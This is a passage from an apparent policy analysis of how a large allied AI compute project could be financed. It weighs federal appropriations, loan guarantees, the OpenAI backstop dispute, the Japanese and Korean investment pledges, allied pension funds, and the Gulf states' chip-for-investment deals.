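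The table compares the yearly cost of the three project sizes with those totals. The last two rows come from the Congressional Research Service's 2009 study *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, which gives each program's share in its most expensive year.

| | Cost per year | Share of GDP | Share of federal spending | Share of defense spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
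| 1 GW | $9 billion | 0.03% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 5 GW | $44 billion | 0.13% | 0.6% | 5% |
| 20 GW | $176 billion | 0.5% | 2.3% | 20% |
| Manhattan Project, peak year | | 0.4% | 1.0% | |
| Apollo, peak year | | 0.4% | 2.2% | |

The 20 GW project would take a slightly larger share of the economy than either program did at its peak, and about the same share of federal spending as Apollo. But it would cost that much every year for five years. By the fifth year, electricity and replacement chips could raise the bill above $300 billion.

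The Manhattan Project cost $22 billion in 2008 dollars, and Apollo cost $98 billion. Prices have risen by roughly half since 2008, so those figures are about $33 billion and $147 billion today. A 1 GW project would cost more than the Manhattan Project, and a 5 GW project would cost more than Apollo.

Funding for both programs fell quickly after the peak. That did little harm, because most of the expensive development was finished. But an AI project would have to keep replacing its chips, so it would fall behind if Congress cut its funding.

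### Deficits and interest

The government is already borrowing heavily. In fiscal 2026 it collected $5.40 trillion and spent $7.40 trillion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026), a Reuters story. Its total debt has passed $40 trillion. It owes about $32 trillion of that to outside investors and most of the rest to its own trust funds. Net interest came to $1.05 trillion (Ma, 2026, *U.S. debt interest payments hit $3 billion a day*), more than the country spends on defense.

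New borrowing also costs more than CBO forecast in February. On October 8, 2026, the ten-year Treasury yield was more than a percentage point above that forecast, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *CBO Finds Rising Rates Could Explode the Debt* (2026). The next table therefore uses a 5.3% interest rate, one percentage point above CBO's forecast for 2027.

| | CBO forecast for 2027 | With $100 billion a year more | With $500 billion a year more |
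|---|---|---|---|
| Deficit | $1.89 trillion | $1.99 trillion | $2.39 trillion |
| Deficit as a share of GDP | 5.7% | 6.0% | 7.2% |
| Extra debt after five years, before interest | | $0.5 trillion | $2.5 trillion |
| Extra interest each year by then | | $27 billion | $133 billion |

Spending an extra $100 billion a year would hardly change the federal government's finances. An extra $500 billion a year would, but it would pay for about 57 GW in five years, nearly three times the capacity of the largest project considered here.

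The indirect cost could be larger than the table suggests. CBO estimates that if interest rates stay half a point above its forecast through 2036, total deficits will be nearly $2 trillion higher. By the same ratio, if the project's borrowing raised rates by 0.05 points, the government would pay almost $200 billion more over the decade, mostly on debt unrelated to AI.

So the United States has the economic capacity to pay, but it also needs the political capacity. A majority in Congress would have to prefer the project to other uses of the money every year. To pay for 20 GW without borrowing, Congress would have to raise about 6% more from the individual income tax or cut annual nondefense appropriations by about 18%. Few members would want to defend either choice in an election.

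Congress can appropriate large sums when it sees a threat. President Trump ordered a national missile defense system in 2025, and CBO estimates that it could cost more than $1 trillion over 20 years. That is about $50 billion a year, or slightly more than the 5 GW project.

The government could also make sovereign money unnecessary by covering only the sovereign funds' share of the cost. In the example of a $500 billion build, that share was $10 billion a year, or about 0.13% of federal spending.

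### What Congress has offered the Genesis Mission

The best recent test of the government's political capacity to pay is the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's program to double the productivity of American science with AI within a decade. The White House asked for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office in fiscal 2027. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that both chambers rejected the request. A Senate draft would provide at most about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three offices, enough to buy about 0.01 GW at $44 billion per gigawatt.

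About 15 federal agencies have also committed more than $5 billion to the program, and companies have promised $2.5 billion in computing, model access and similar support. In October, the department announced $159 million in new project awards and $96 million for early-career researchers (Graham, 2026, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*). Even if all of the $7.5 billion from agencies and companies went into data centers, which it won't, it would pay for less than a fifth of a gigawatt.

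Darío Gil, who runs the program, told Wilkinson that a lack of money limits what it can do. In Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, he disputes reports that the department is diverting other research funds to Genesis. Scientists will probably make the same complaint about any AI project that shares a budget with them.

The $10 billion a year needed to replace sovereign funds is more than 20 times what the Senate offered Genesis. Genesis is not an attempt to build AGI, and members of Congress who refused it $1.2 billion might vote for much more if they thought China was about to win a race. But its backers already compare it to the Manhattan Project, and that has not persuaded the appropriators.

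### Five ways to pay

An appropriation is the simplest method. Congress provides the money, an agency spends it, and every dollar of compute adds a dollar to federal spending. But a project that has to sign 15-year leases can't easily depend on short-term funding. The Energy Department, for example, has been running on a stopgap law that holds it to 2026 funding levels and expires on December 11.

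A loan costs the budget much less than its face value because the government expects to get most of the money back. Since 1990, when the government makes a loan, budget rules have counted only its expected lifetime cost, mainly from defaults. The Energy Department's loan office can cover up to 80% of an eligible project's cost, leaving the owners to raise at least 20%. But Congress created the office for energy projects, so it could finance a data center's power plant much more easily than its chips.

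A guarantee follows the same budget rule, but a private lender supplies the cash.

The government could also buy computing time in advance, much as it ordered Covid vaccines before the trials had finished. A developer could then borrow against the contract, as SB Energy hopes to do with OpenAI's lease. In Epoch's model, the owner of a 1 GW data center needs about $8.5 billion a year to break even, so a five-year contract would cost at least $43 billion. An agency might need Congress to provide the full amount before signing, unless the law let it fund the contract one year at a time. The main risk to taxpayers is paying for computing that has become obsolete or that the government doesn't need.

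Finally, the government could buy shares. In August 2025 it took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, using grants it had already awarded but not yet paid. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. Buying shares costs more upfront than guaranteeing a loan, but the public gains if the company succeeds. By contrast, the Energy Department earned only interest on its loan to Tesla, and it lost about half a billion dollars on its loan guarantee for the solar company Solyndra.

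The government could replace a sovereign fund's equity most directly by buying new shares. Many of the government stakes that politicians discuss wouldn't provide new money. For example, if AI companies gave the government 5% of their shares for free, as Altman has floated, they would have no more money for compute than before.

### What a guarantee buys and what it risks

Suppose Congress provides $10 billion. As a grant, it would pay for 0.23 GW.

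Now suppose the government uses the $10 billion to guarantee loans instead. Budget officials expect 20% of the loans to default and expect to recover half the value of those loans by selling chips and buildings. The expected loss is 20% × 50%, or 10 cents per dollar lent, so the $10 billion supports $100 billion of loans. If lenders cover two thirds of the cost, as at Abilene, owners add $50 billion of equity. The $150 billion total pays for 3.4 GW, 15 times as much as the grant would.

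Someone, perhaps a sovereign fund, still has to provide the $50 billion of equity. But once the government has promised to cover lenders' losses, they have little reason to care how much equity the project has, so the government sets the requirement. If it required only 10% equity, owners could build $111 billion of data centers with $11 billion of their own money. The project would then need much less sovereign money, but taxpayers would start losing money much sooner if it failed.

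| Outcome for $100 billion of guaranteed loans | Share of loans that default | Share recovered | Taxpayer's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| As budgeted | 20% | 50% | $10 billion |
| Worse than expected | 50% | 40% | $30 billion |
| Severe AI slump | 80% | 20% | $64 billion |
| Total failure | 100% | 0% | $100 billion |

A grant costs $10 billion in every row, while a guarantee could cost nothing or ten times the budgeted amount.

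The loss the government budgets for is also one of the less likely outcomes. Because AI borrowers would tend to fail together, an average default rate of 20% might mean a four-in-five chance that almost nobody defaults and a one-in-five chance that almost everybody does. In the second case, taxpayers would lose about $50 billion even after the expected recoveries. Congress wouldn't vote on the extra money, because existing law automatically provides funding for losses above the original estimate.

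### The dispute over OpenAI's backstop

OpenAI had been asking for federal help before the subject became controversial. In March 2025 it wrote to the White House science office in favor of tax credits, loans and other support for AI infrastructure, according to *Warren Presses OpenAI CEO on Spending Commitments and Bailout Requests* (2026), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office. That autumn it suggested extending a 35% tax credit for chip manufacturing to AI data centers, server makers and parts for the electricity grid, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025) reports. If the credit covered everything in a data center, it would be worth about $15 billion per gigawatt, or roughly the third of the cost that lenders wanted the owners to contribute at Abilene.

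On November 5, 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested in an interview that the government could provide a backstop for chip financing. She said a guarantee would "really drop the cost of the financing" and let OpenAI borrow more, according to SpaceDaily's *After criticism, OpenAI retracts government guarantee idea* (2025), an AFP story. Friar is right that a guarantee would lower borrowing costs. Oracle paid 7.000–8.650% on its November 2026 notes, while the Treasury can borrow at about 5.3%, a gap worth $1.7–3.4 billion a year on $100 billion of debt. But much of that saving would come from taxpayers taking on the risk that Oracle's lenders charge for.

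The idea was dropped within about a day. Friar said the word "backstop" had "muddied the point". David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout and said the country had at least five major developers of frontier models, so others would replace any that failed (The Edge Singapore). Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centers and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions (Bloomberg, *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI*, 2025). But he acknowledged discussing loan guarantees for chip factories.

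In a January 2026 letter, Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked Altman how OpenAI would pay for commitments of nearly $1.4 trillion. Warren accused the company of keeping profits private while passing losses to the public, but also called tax credits and loan guarantees important tools for supporting critical industries. Warren's objection to how risk and gains are split leaves room for a guarantee that comes with a public stake.

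Nine months after the dispute, OpenAI got a large guarantee from Nvidia instead, which suggests that the federal guarantee would have been cheaper but wasn't necessary.

### Congress before and after the 2026 election

Opposition to bailouts has hardened since. On October 28, 2026, Representatives Greg Casar and Maxine Waters proposed a resolution against federal rescues of AI companies and of financial firms that fail because they invested in AI. They want such firms to go through bankruptcy instead, according to Luckey (2026), in *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies*. The resolution isn't binding, but some conservatives support it. Bolt (2026), in *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts*, urges Republicans to embrace the idea.

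The outgoing Congress is considering the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which would speed up permits. Faster permits would help a project build sooner, but they wouldn't supply any of its equity. *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* (Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, 2026) calls the bill part of a White House plan to protect the AI industry from economic reality, but "bailout" is a stretch for a permitting bill.

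Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. Raskin and Karlsson (2026) argue in *Comments from the Editors* that opposition to data centers played a critical role in the party's victory. They oppose the permitting bill, so they have a reason to emphasize that explanation, but new members who campaigned against data centers are unlikely to begin by subsidizing them.

Warren and Waters are also likely to chair the banking committees of their chambers. Those committees oversee the Defense Production Act, which lets the president guarantee loans to industries that matter for national defense and is therefore an obvious route to a federal backstop. The new Congress will probably resist a guarantee for OpenAI or any other single company. It might be more open to a publicly owned project, but nobody has put one to a vote, and Trump would have to sign the bill.

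A crisis could change this quickly. In September 2008 the House voted down a $700 billion rescue of the banks, then passed a revised version four days later, after share prices plunged. An AI project shouldn't plan on similar treatment, but lenders may expect it anyway.

### The case against public money

Critics of public funding can point to waste in past projects. The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion, about 15 times its first estimate of roughly $148 million. Congressional leaders approved effectively unlimited funding while knowing almost nothing about the work. The government set up the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to support large fuel projects that industry wouldn't finance, but it closed in 1986 after energy prices fell and the Reagan administration withdrew its support.

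The Congressional Research Service thinks the Manhattan Project and Apollo succeeded partly because each had one clear goal and the government was the customer. The energy programs had several goals and had to sell their technology to private buyers. By that standard, a government laboratory that builds AI for member states has reasonable prospects, although "build AGI" is a much vaguer goal than landing on the moon. A consortium that also has to serve paying customers looks more like the energy programs.

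Political control is a more serious objection. President Trump has been considering government stakes in AI companies, and Kyrylenko (2026), in *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes*, warns that such stakes would concentrate even more power in Washington. An administration that owned part of every leading developer could favor its friends or pressure a company to change its models' output. The Intel terms, with no board seat and limited votes, reduce that risk but don't remove it, because the government also regulates the companies and buys from them. If the project refused public money and sold shares to Abu Dhabi instead, it would still have a government as a shareholder.

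In the markets of 2026, the strongest objection to federal funding is that private money is already available. A federal subsidy for a company as popular with investors as Anthropic would mostly enrich its shareholders. This objection fails for a project with no customers, and it would weaken in a slump.

Sacks's argument would also not apply to a joint project. The government can let one of five developers fail because the other four remain. If an allied project merged them, there would be no replacement, and no president could easily let the project go bankrupt. Lenders would know this and probably treat its debt as partly guaranteed, even if Congress had not voted for a guarantee. Taxpayers would then carry much of the risk anyway, so Congress would do better to set the terms at the start, including a public share of the profits.

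## What could allied governments contribute, and who would set the terms?

Washington can also ask other governments to pay. In 2025 Japan promised to invest $550 billion in the United States and South Korea promised $350 billion, both in return for lower tariffs. Most of this is state-directed capital, and the US president chooses what it pays for.

### What Japan agreed to

The US-Japan *Memorandum of Understanding* of September 4, 2025 sets out how Japan's pledge works. An investment committee under the US commerce secretary recommends projects, and the president picks from its list. A second committee with Japanese members can comment on legal and strategic questions first, but it has no veto. After the president chooses a project, Japan has at least 45 business days to send the dollars. The United States sets up and manages a separate company for each investment, and Japan has no say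 in running it. In return, the United States should choose Japanese suppliers over comparable foreign ones where feasible.

The memorandum splits the cash equally between the United States and Japan until each has received a set amount, then gives the United States 90% and Japan 10%. The set amount covers interest on Japan's money plus an installment of principal, spread over the life of the project or 20 years, whichever is shorter. The amount appears to apply to each year separately, so the 90/10 split could begin in the first year with enough cash to pay both sides that amount, long before Japan has its money back. Press accounts disagree about who gets the profits, and *日本豪擲5500億美元投資美國 核能建設獲2000億鉅資* (方, 2026) wrongly reports that Japan gets 90% once it has recovered its money.

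Suppose Japan lends $10 billion to a 20-year project at 6% interest. In the first year, the project would owe Japan $0.6 billion in interest and $0.5 billion in principal, a total of $1.1 billion. The table shows what each side would receive.

| Cash the project pays out in year one | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $0.50 billion | $0.50 billion |
| $2.2 billion | $1.10 billion | $1.10 billion |
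| $3 billion | $1.18 billion | $1.82 billion |
| $3 billion, after Japan has refused to fund another project | $0.70 billion | $2.30 billion |

Japan gets its full $1.1 billion in a given year only if the project pays out $2.2 billion, or 22% of the original investment. Few power plants earn a return close to that. Any shortfall carries over to later years, but a plant that paid out $1 billion every year for 20 years would only return Japan's $10 billion, without interest. The memorandum allows some adjustment, so the final terms for each company may be more favorable to Japan.

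Japan can refuse to fund a project after consulting the United States. If it refuses, it loses its priority claim to interest, apparently on its other investments, until the Americans have gained as much as Japan declined to pay. The last row of the table shows the effect.

The president may also raise tariffs on Japanese goods to any rate he chooses. Bloomberg Law's *Japan Risks Tariffs Hike If It Shuns Trump Investment Picks* (2025) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warning that tariffs would go "back up" if Japan didn't keep to the terms. The agreed rate is 15%, and Trump had threatened 25%. Japan sells the United States roughly $150 billion of goods a year, so a 25% rate would add about $15 billion a year in tariffs if trade stayed the same.

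### Where the dollars come from

Two Japanese state institutions carry most of the risk. The Japan Bank for International Cooperation (JBIC) lends about a third of the money. Commercial banks lend the rest, and Nippon Export and Investment Insurance (NEXI) covers them against losses.

Japan's banks have been reluctant even with that cover. They hold mostly yen, and borrowing dollars for decades is expensive, according to FX168's *美日传大消息！路透：摩根大通等银行拟助力日本5500亿美元对美投资融资* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report. Japan therefore turned to American banks. Jiji Press' *JBIC, 2 American Banks to Lend 4.6 B. Dollars for U.S. Projects* (2026) reports that Citibank and JPMorgan joined JBIC in August 2026 in lending $4.61 billion for gas plants in Pennsylvania and Texas. The two American banks supplied about two thirds of the money.

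So about $3 billion of this nominally Japanese investment came from American banks. Japan's main contribution to that part was a promise to cover any losses, as a US federal loan guarantee would have done. The United States already had the dollars, so it didn't need foreign capital for that part. It used Japan's taxpayers to avoid asking its own to bear the risk.

JBIC would struggle to supply its third of the full $550 billion, about $183 billion. By law, its loans and other credit can't exceed 11 times its capital. That limit is about ¥40 trillion, and JBIC had used ¥17.6 trillion of it by March 2026. The remaining ¥22 trillion is worth about $145 billion at recent exchange rates, and JBIC has other borrowers. It has asked the Japanese government for another ¥378 billion of capital, which would raise the limit by about ¥4 trillion.

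### How much Japan has committed

The best public figures come from a Finance Ministry paper of October 28, 2026, which 春夏冬 (2026) summarizes in *対米投資のJBIC事業規模10兆円、財務省が圧縮を論点に 融資承諾は見込み総額の約8.4％*.

| | Amount | Share of the pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge | $550 billion | 100% |
| Seven announced projects, at their expected cost | About $130 billion | 24% |
| Loans signed by the end of September 2026 | $11.0 billion | 2% |
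| JBIC's part of those loans | $3.7 billion | 0.7% |

Even the $11 billion counts signed loans, and borrowers may not have received all of it. There is no public total for cash paid.

Under the memorandum, Japan is expected to invest the money by January 19, 2029, the last full day of Trump's term. Lenders signed the first loans in April 2026 and had signed $11 billion by September, or about $2 billion a month. To finish on time, they would need to sign nearly $20 billion a month from October 2026. Large projects borrow more as construction proceeds, so lending should speed up, but a tenfold increase is hard to believe.

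Energy and minerals took up the first two rounds. *Japan says progress made on $550B pact* (Stan, 2026) reports that Japan's trade minister, Ryosei Akazawa, promised in September that AI and chips would carry "very significant weight" in the third. The governments then chose a chip factory in New York State that could cost up to $21 billion. The memorandum also lists AI as a target sector, so a president could in principle ask Japan to fund data centers for an allied project.

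The law governing JBIC would limit such a request. The bank may lend only when it judges repayment certain, and the memorandum requires each country to follow its domestic law. This would rule out a laboratory that only trains models and earns nothing, though a data center with a solvent tenant might qualify.

### The gas plant in Ohio

The gas plant that is to power OpenAI's leased campus in Pike County is the largest project for which lenders had signed loans by the end of September 2026. SoftBank's SB Energy would operate the 9.2 GW plant, which would cost $33 billion, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Trump Announces Largest-Ever U.S. Gas-Fired Plant Coming to Ohio* (2026). That is $3.6 billion per gigawatt, somewhat above the $2.2–3.2 billion that McKinsey assumes for generation and transmission.

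On April 17, 2026, JBIC agreed to lend about $630 million to Japan Invest 3, a US company in which JBIC also holds equity. Private lenders, with NEXI's insurance, brought the total to $1.885 billion, according to JBIC's *Financing for Natural Gas Generation Project in United States* (2026). Japan Invest 3 then puts the money into the plant. By the end of September, signed loans for Ohio had reached $5.9 billion, about 18% of the cost. That figure probably includes a second loan that JBIC announced on October 9, since the bank took two weeks to announce the first.

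In February, JBIC put the plant in Category A, its class for projects with potentially serious environmental effects, and was still waiting for an environmental assessment (JBIC's *Natural Gas Generation Project* (2026)). It signed the first loan only two months later. Toyo Keizai (2026), a Japanese business magazine, criticizes the bank for lending before the environmental checks were finished and warns that Japanese taxpayers could bear the losses.

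The plant's size is a risk. If the data center campus shrinks or opens late, the plant will need other customers for a very large amount of electricity. *A Massive, Trump-Backed Power Plant May Be Too Big to Succeed* (Gearino, 2026) cites analysts who see more potential pitfalls than promise in the plant. The local terms for the data centers also aren't final. On November 18, Pike County (2026) published a proposal and asked residents to comment before it reached an agreement with SB Energy.

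At Epoch's price of $44 billion per gigawatt, the campus's 8 GW of servers and buildings would cost about $350 billion. Japan's $33 billion would cover less than a tenth of the cost of the plant and campus together. The plant still matters, because the campus can't run without power and developers often wait years for a grid connection. But another lender could have financed a power plant with a 20-year tenant next door, at least if someone guaranteed the tenant. Japan's money probably did more to save time and move risk abroad than to make the campus possible.

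### Korea's $350 billion

South Korea negotiated a slower schedule. It pledged $200 billion in cash and $150 billion for shipbuilding, and it doesn't have to send more than $20 billion of the cash in any year (The Korea Times, 2025). The cap protects the won, because Korea has to buy the dollars with won or draw on its reserves, which are only a little over $400 billion. Korea can also ask to change the timing if the payments unsettle the currency market, according to *What the Updated U.S.-Korea Trade Terms Signal for Investors and Policymakers* from the Korea Economic Institute, a Washington research group.

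The other terms resemble Japan's. Washington selects the projects, Seoul funds them, and the United States takes 90% of returns after a project breaks even, according to KEI's *Understanding the $350 Billion MOU Putting Seoul Under Pressure* (2026). Korea did win a commitment to "commercial rationality", meaning the fund should back only projects that can repay the principal. The shipbuilding money has no profit split and includes private investment and guarantees, so it is not useful for funding compute.

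Korea's first project is another gas plant, in Encinal, Texas. 안 (2026), in *30조원 투입해 美 데이터센터 전력 공급… '대미투자 1호' 국회 보고*, reports that the 6.3 GW plant will cost $22.3 billion and power nearby AI data centers. The cost equals 11% of Korea's cash pledge. Yonhap (2026) reported on October 1 that Korea planned a first transfer of $2.2–2.4 billion, about 1% of the pledge.

Even Korea's full $20 billion a year would cover less than half the yearly cost of a 5 GW project, but it would be twice the $10 billion a year that sovereign funds would supply in the $500 billion example.

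### Is coerced money dependable?

The tariff threat has worked so far. In January 2026 Trump threatened to raise tariffs on Korea for failing to carry out its pledge, then withdrew the threat. By that fall Korea had chosen its first project. Japan has a similar incentive, since extra tariffs of $15 billion a year would exceed the total its lenders had signed for by September 2026.

But both governments have reasons to go slowly. Neither agreement is a treaty, and Japan's agreement creates no binding obligations and can be ended by either side with written notice. A government that doubts a project can ask for more studies, as Japan's officials are doing. The Finance Ministry paper questioned whether JBIC needed to plan for ¥10 trillion of US projects in fiscal 2027 when loans were so far behind schedule. It also called for JBIC to publish more about how it would recover the money. In November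 JBIC's chairman asked for a larger Japanese role in choosing projects. JBIC already takes part in the consultation committee, so the request suggests being consulted hasn't given it much influence.

The threat also may not last, because a future president may not want to enforce the pledges, and a court or Congress could limit the president's power to set tariffs. An AI project has to replace its chips every few years, so it would be unwise to rely on a lender that pays mainly to avoid a penalty. Such a lender is better suited to a power plant, where most of the spending happens once.

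Coercion could also make the partnership harder. An allied AGI project would need Japan and Korea to protect its secrets, enforce export controls on chips and perhaps give up training rival models. Washington can't easily get that kind of cooperation by threatening car exports. Founding members would own shares and vote under Forethought's plan, whereas the memorandum has Japan provide the money for an investment without a vote and receive a tenth of the later profits. A Japanese government that accepted those terms for gas plants might reject them for AGI.

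The damage so far seems limited. In June 2026 Japan became the first foreign partner in the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's science program. Each country plans to spend $500 million over five years, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership*. Eleven joint research teams will have access to American supercomputers and Japan's Fugaku. Japan's share is less than a thousandth of its $550 billion pledge, but the two countries split the cost equally and researchers from both benefit.

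### Money that allies could invest by choice

Allied countries also have very large investment funds that could contribute without being threatened. The sizes below are rounded and mostly from 2025, and some are estimates.

| Pool | Size | Can it buy unlisted shares? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway's oil fund | $2 trillion | Only if the company plans to list | At most 10% of a company's votes |
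| GPIF, Japan's public pension fund | $1.8 trillion | Yes, through outside managers | At most 5% in alternative assets |
| Canada's eight largest public pension funds | $1.5 trillion | Yes | Usually at most 30% of the votes for directors |
| Australian pension funds | $2.8 trillion | Yes | Yearly performance test for many funds |
| Singapore's GIC and Temasek | Over $1 trillion | Yes | Few formal limits |

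Norway's fund is the largest single pool of capital and one of the least useful to a new project. It can buy shares in a listed company such as Anthropic, but the company gets no new money when the fund buys them from another investor. The fund could provide new money by buying bonds or new shares in a listing. It could not take an ordinary stake in an unlisted consortium unless Norway changed the fund's mandate.

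GPIF has more room. Its 5% limit on alternative assets, which include infrastructure and private equity, would allow about $90 billion, and it has used less than half of that. However, Japanese law requires GPIF to invest solely for the benefit of pensioners, so Tokyo isn't supposed to direct the pension fund to support a trade deal, as it can with JBIC.

Canadian and Australian funds are probably the best alternative to Gulf money. They have long experience with infrastructure, and a data center with a 15-year lease is the sort of asset they like. Canada's funds operate at arm's length from politicians, and most Australian funds are private trusts, so much of this money isn't strictly foreign sovereign capital. Singapore's GIC and Temasek are sovereign, and they already own shares in leading AI companies.

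If the Canadian, Australian and Singaporean pools put 1% of their assets into the $500 billion build, they would supply over $50 billion, enough to replace the assumed sovereign share. An investment of that size is plausible if the project has paying customers. But some of these funds already own a lot of AI stock, and they must put savers' returns ahead of an alliance's goals. An Australian fund that lagged its benchmark because of one large stake could fail its performance test, and after two failures in a row it couldn't accept new members.

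The European Investment Bank, which the EU's member states own, provides roughly €100 billion of financing a year, about nine tenths of it inside the EU. It could therefore help pay for an allied data center in France or Sweden much more easily than one in Ohio. The EU's trade deal with the United States commits the EU to buying at least $40 billion of American AI chips, Stan reports. Those purchases bring revenue to Nvidia but no equity to an allied project, and the deal contains no investment fund like Japan's.

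None of these investors would suit a project without revenue, so allied governments would have to fund it from their budgets, as Congress would. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia have a combined GDP of roughly $35 trillion. If they each paid 0.1% of GDP, they would raise $35 billion a year, about four fifths of the cost of the 5 GW project. European NATO members might count some of their contribution toward their promise to spend 1.5% of GDP on defense-related infrastructure and innovation by 2035.

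Allied parliaments would want something in return for funding the project, probably voting rights in it, access to the models and some of the data centers. Washington would have to share control to get this money, which it has not had to do with Japan's $550 billion.

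## What have the Gulf states received alongside their investments?

Japan and South Korea pledged money to keep American tariffs down, but the Gulf states wanted American AI chips, which they have needed US licenses to buy since 2023. Washington has since approved hundreds of thousands of chips for the region, while Gulf funds have bought shares in American AI companies. Under the test of need, any chips that Washington grants in return count against the money.

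### Microsoft's deal with G42

In the first big exchange, the investor was American. Microsoft put $1.5 billion into G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, in April 2024. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, G42 agreed to run its software on Microsoft's cloud, and the two companies gave security assurances to the US and UAE governments. US officials had worried for years about G42's Chinese connections. Before the deal, G42 said it was removing Huawei equipment and had sold its holdings in Chinese companies.

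G42 has about as much access to capital as any company in the world, so it hardly needed $1.5 billion. It gave up its Chinese suppliers because it needed American chips. The deal's weakness is that outsiders can't check much of it, because the companies never published the assurances.

### The May 2025 agreement

During President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the US and UAE governments announced a 5 GW AI campus there. G42 will build the campus and run it with American companies, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Only American cloud companies and other approved providers may use the computing power. The campus is meant to serve customers within 3,200 km, where nearly half the world's people live. An allied project that only trained models would have little use for such a site.

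The first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster that G42 is building for OpenAI and Oracle. Its backers planned to switch on the first 200 MW in 2026.

The United States also planned to approve up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. That figure comes from a Bloomberg story in The Star, *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025). TechInformed reports that the arrangement runs at least through 2027 and possibly to 2030.

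Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, expects about 27,000 Nvidia chips to need up to 84 MW, or around 3 kW per chip. At that rate, a full year's quota of 500,000 chips would need about 1.5 GW, and G42's fifth would need 0.3 GW. Oracle planned to pay about $100,000 per chip at Abilene, so the full quota might cost $50 billion.

In return, the UAE promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, or $140 billion a year, roughly a quarter of its economic output. The UAE hasn't broken the pledge down into projects, and it will probably either miss the target or count investments it would have made anyway.

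### Does any rule tie chips to investment?

The May 2025 agreement ties the UAE's access to chips to its investment in the US, but no published regulation does. The White House (2025) announced that the UAE would invest in, build or finance US data centers "at least as large and as powerful" as those in the UAE. Bloomberg described a different formula, in which the UAE matches the value of its chip shipments with US investment, dollar for dollar. For 1 GW in Abu Dhabi, Epoch's prices imply about $44 billion of investment in the US under the first formula and about $30 billion under the second.

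Washington held chips back at first. Its first licenses under the agreement went to American customers, including Oracle, for projects in the UAE, and none went to G42, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025). People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the timing of further licenses would depend partly on the UAE's investment plans. G42 won its first approval about six weeks later, but nobody has published how much the UAE had invested by then.

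In early 2026, US officials considered extending the idea to other countries. Reuters reporters Alper and Nellis saw a draft rule that might require countries wanting 200,000 or more chips to invest in American data centers or give security guarantees. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft that March, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

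The rule that did take effect, in July 2026, applies only to the UAE and contains no investment test. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists Emirati investment, "valued at over $1 trillion", among the reasons for the change. That figure must include pledges, since official statistics have put Emirati direct investment in the tens of billions. The same rule provides for a favorable review when MGX, a fund that invests in American AI companies, applies to send chips and servers to the UAE.

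Suppose an allied project took $50 billion from the UAE, the sovereign share in the $500 billion example, on the dollar-for-dollar terms Bloomberg reported. The UAE could then expect about $50 billion of chips, or 1.5 GW. That equals 13% of the project's 11 GW, though American companies would use most of it and G42's part would equal only about 3%. The project would lose almost nothing if chips were plentiful, but in a shortage it could lose more compute by taking the Gulf money than by paying the extra $1.5 billion a year that private investors might charge.

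### Chips approved and delivered

The approvals are public, at least in outline. Deliveries mostly aren't.

| Date | Recipient | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Microsoft, in the UAE | Equivalent of over 60,000 A100s |
| October 2025 | Oracle and other American customers, in the UAE | Several billion dollars of Nvidia chips |
| November 2025 | G42 | Up to 35,000 GB300s |
| November 2025 | Humain, Saudi Arabia | Up to 35,000 GB300s |
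| July 2026 | UAE government, G42, its affiliate Core42 and eight American companies | No license needed and no cap in the rule |
| November 2026 | Qatar | Up to 300,000 chips through 2028 |

The license in the first row may cover only about 7,500 actual chips. Associated Press' *Microsoft to send Nvidia’s top AI chips to the UAE* (2025) reports more than 60,000, but Microsoft was counting in A100s, a model from 2020, and planned to ship GB300s, each equivalent to perhaps eight A100s.

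The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* approved exports to G42 and Humain of "up to 35,000" GB300s or their equivalent. This could mean 35,000 each or in total; the table uses 35,000 each. Either way it is a small start, since 35,000 chips at 3 kW each need about 0.1 GW, a tenth of Stargate UAE's capacity.

*Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) reports that Humain planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips and build a 500 MW data center with Elon Musk. Humain now expects to install 27,000 chips, less than 5% of the planned number, in phases starting in late 2026. In May 2025, Saudi Arabia promised to invest $600 billion in the United States, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic $600 Billion Investment Commitment* (2025).

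Qatar has the largest approval that specifies a number of chips. Its national AI company, QAI, may receive up to 100,000 chips, and American companies may install up to 200,000 in their own data centers there. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) mentions Qatar's promise of a $1.2 trillion economic partnership but doesn't make the chip approval conditional on it.

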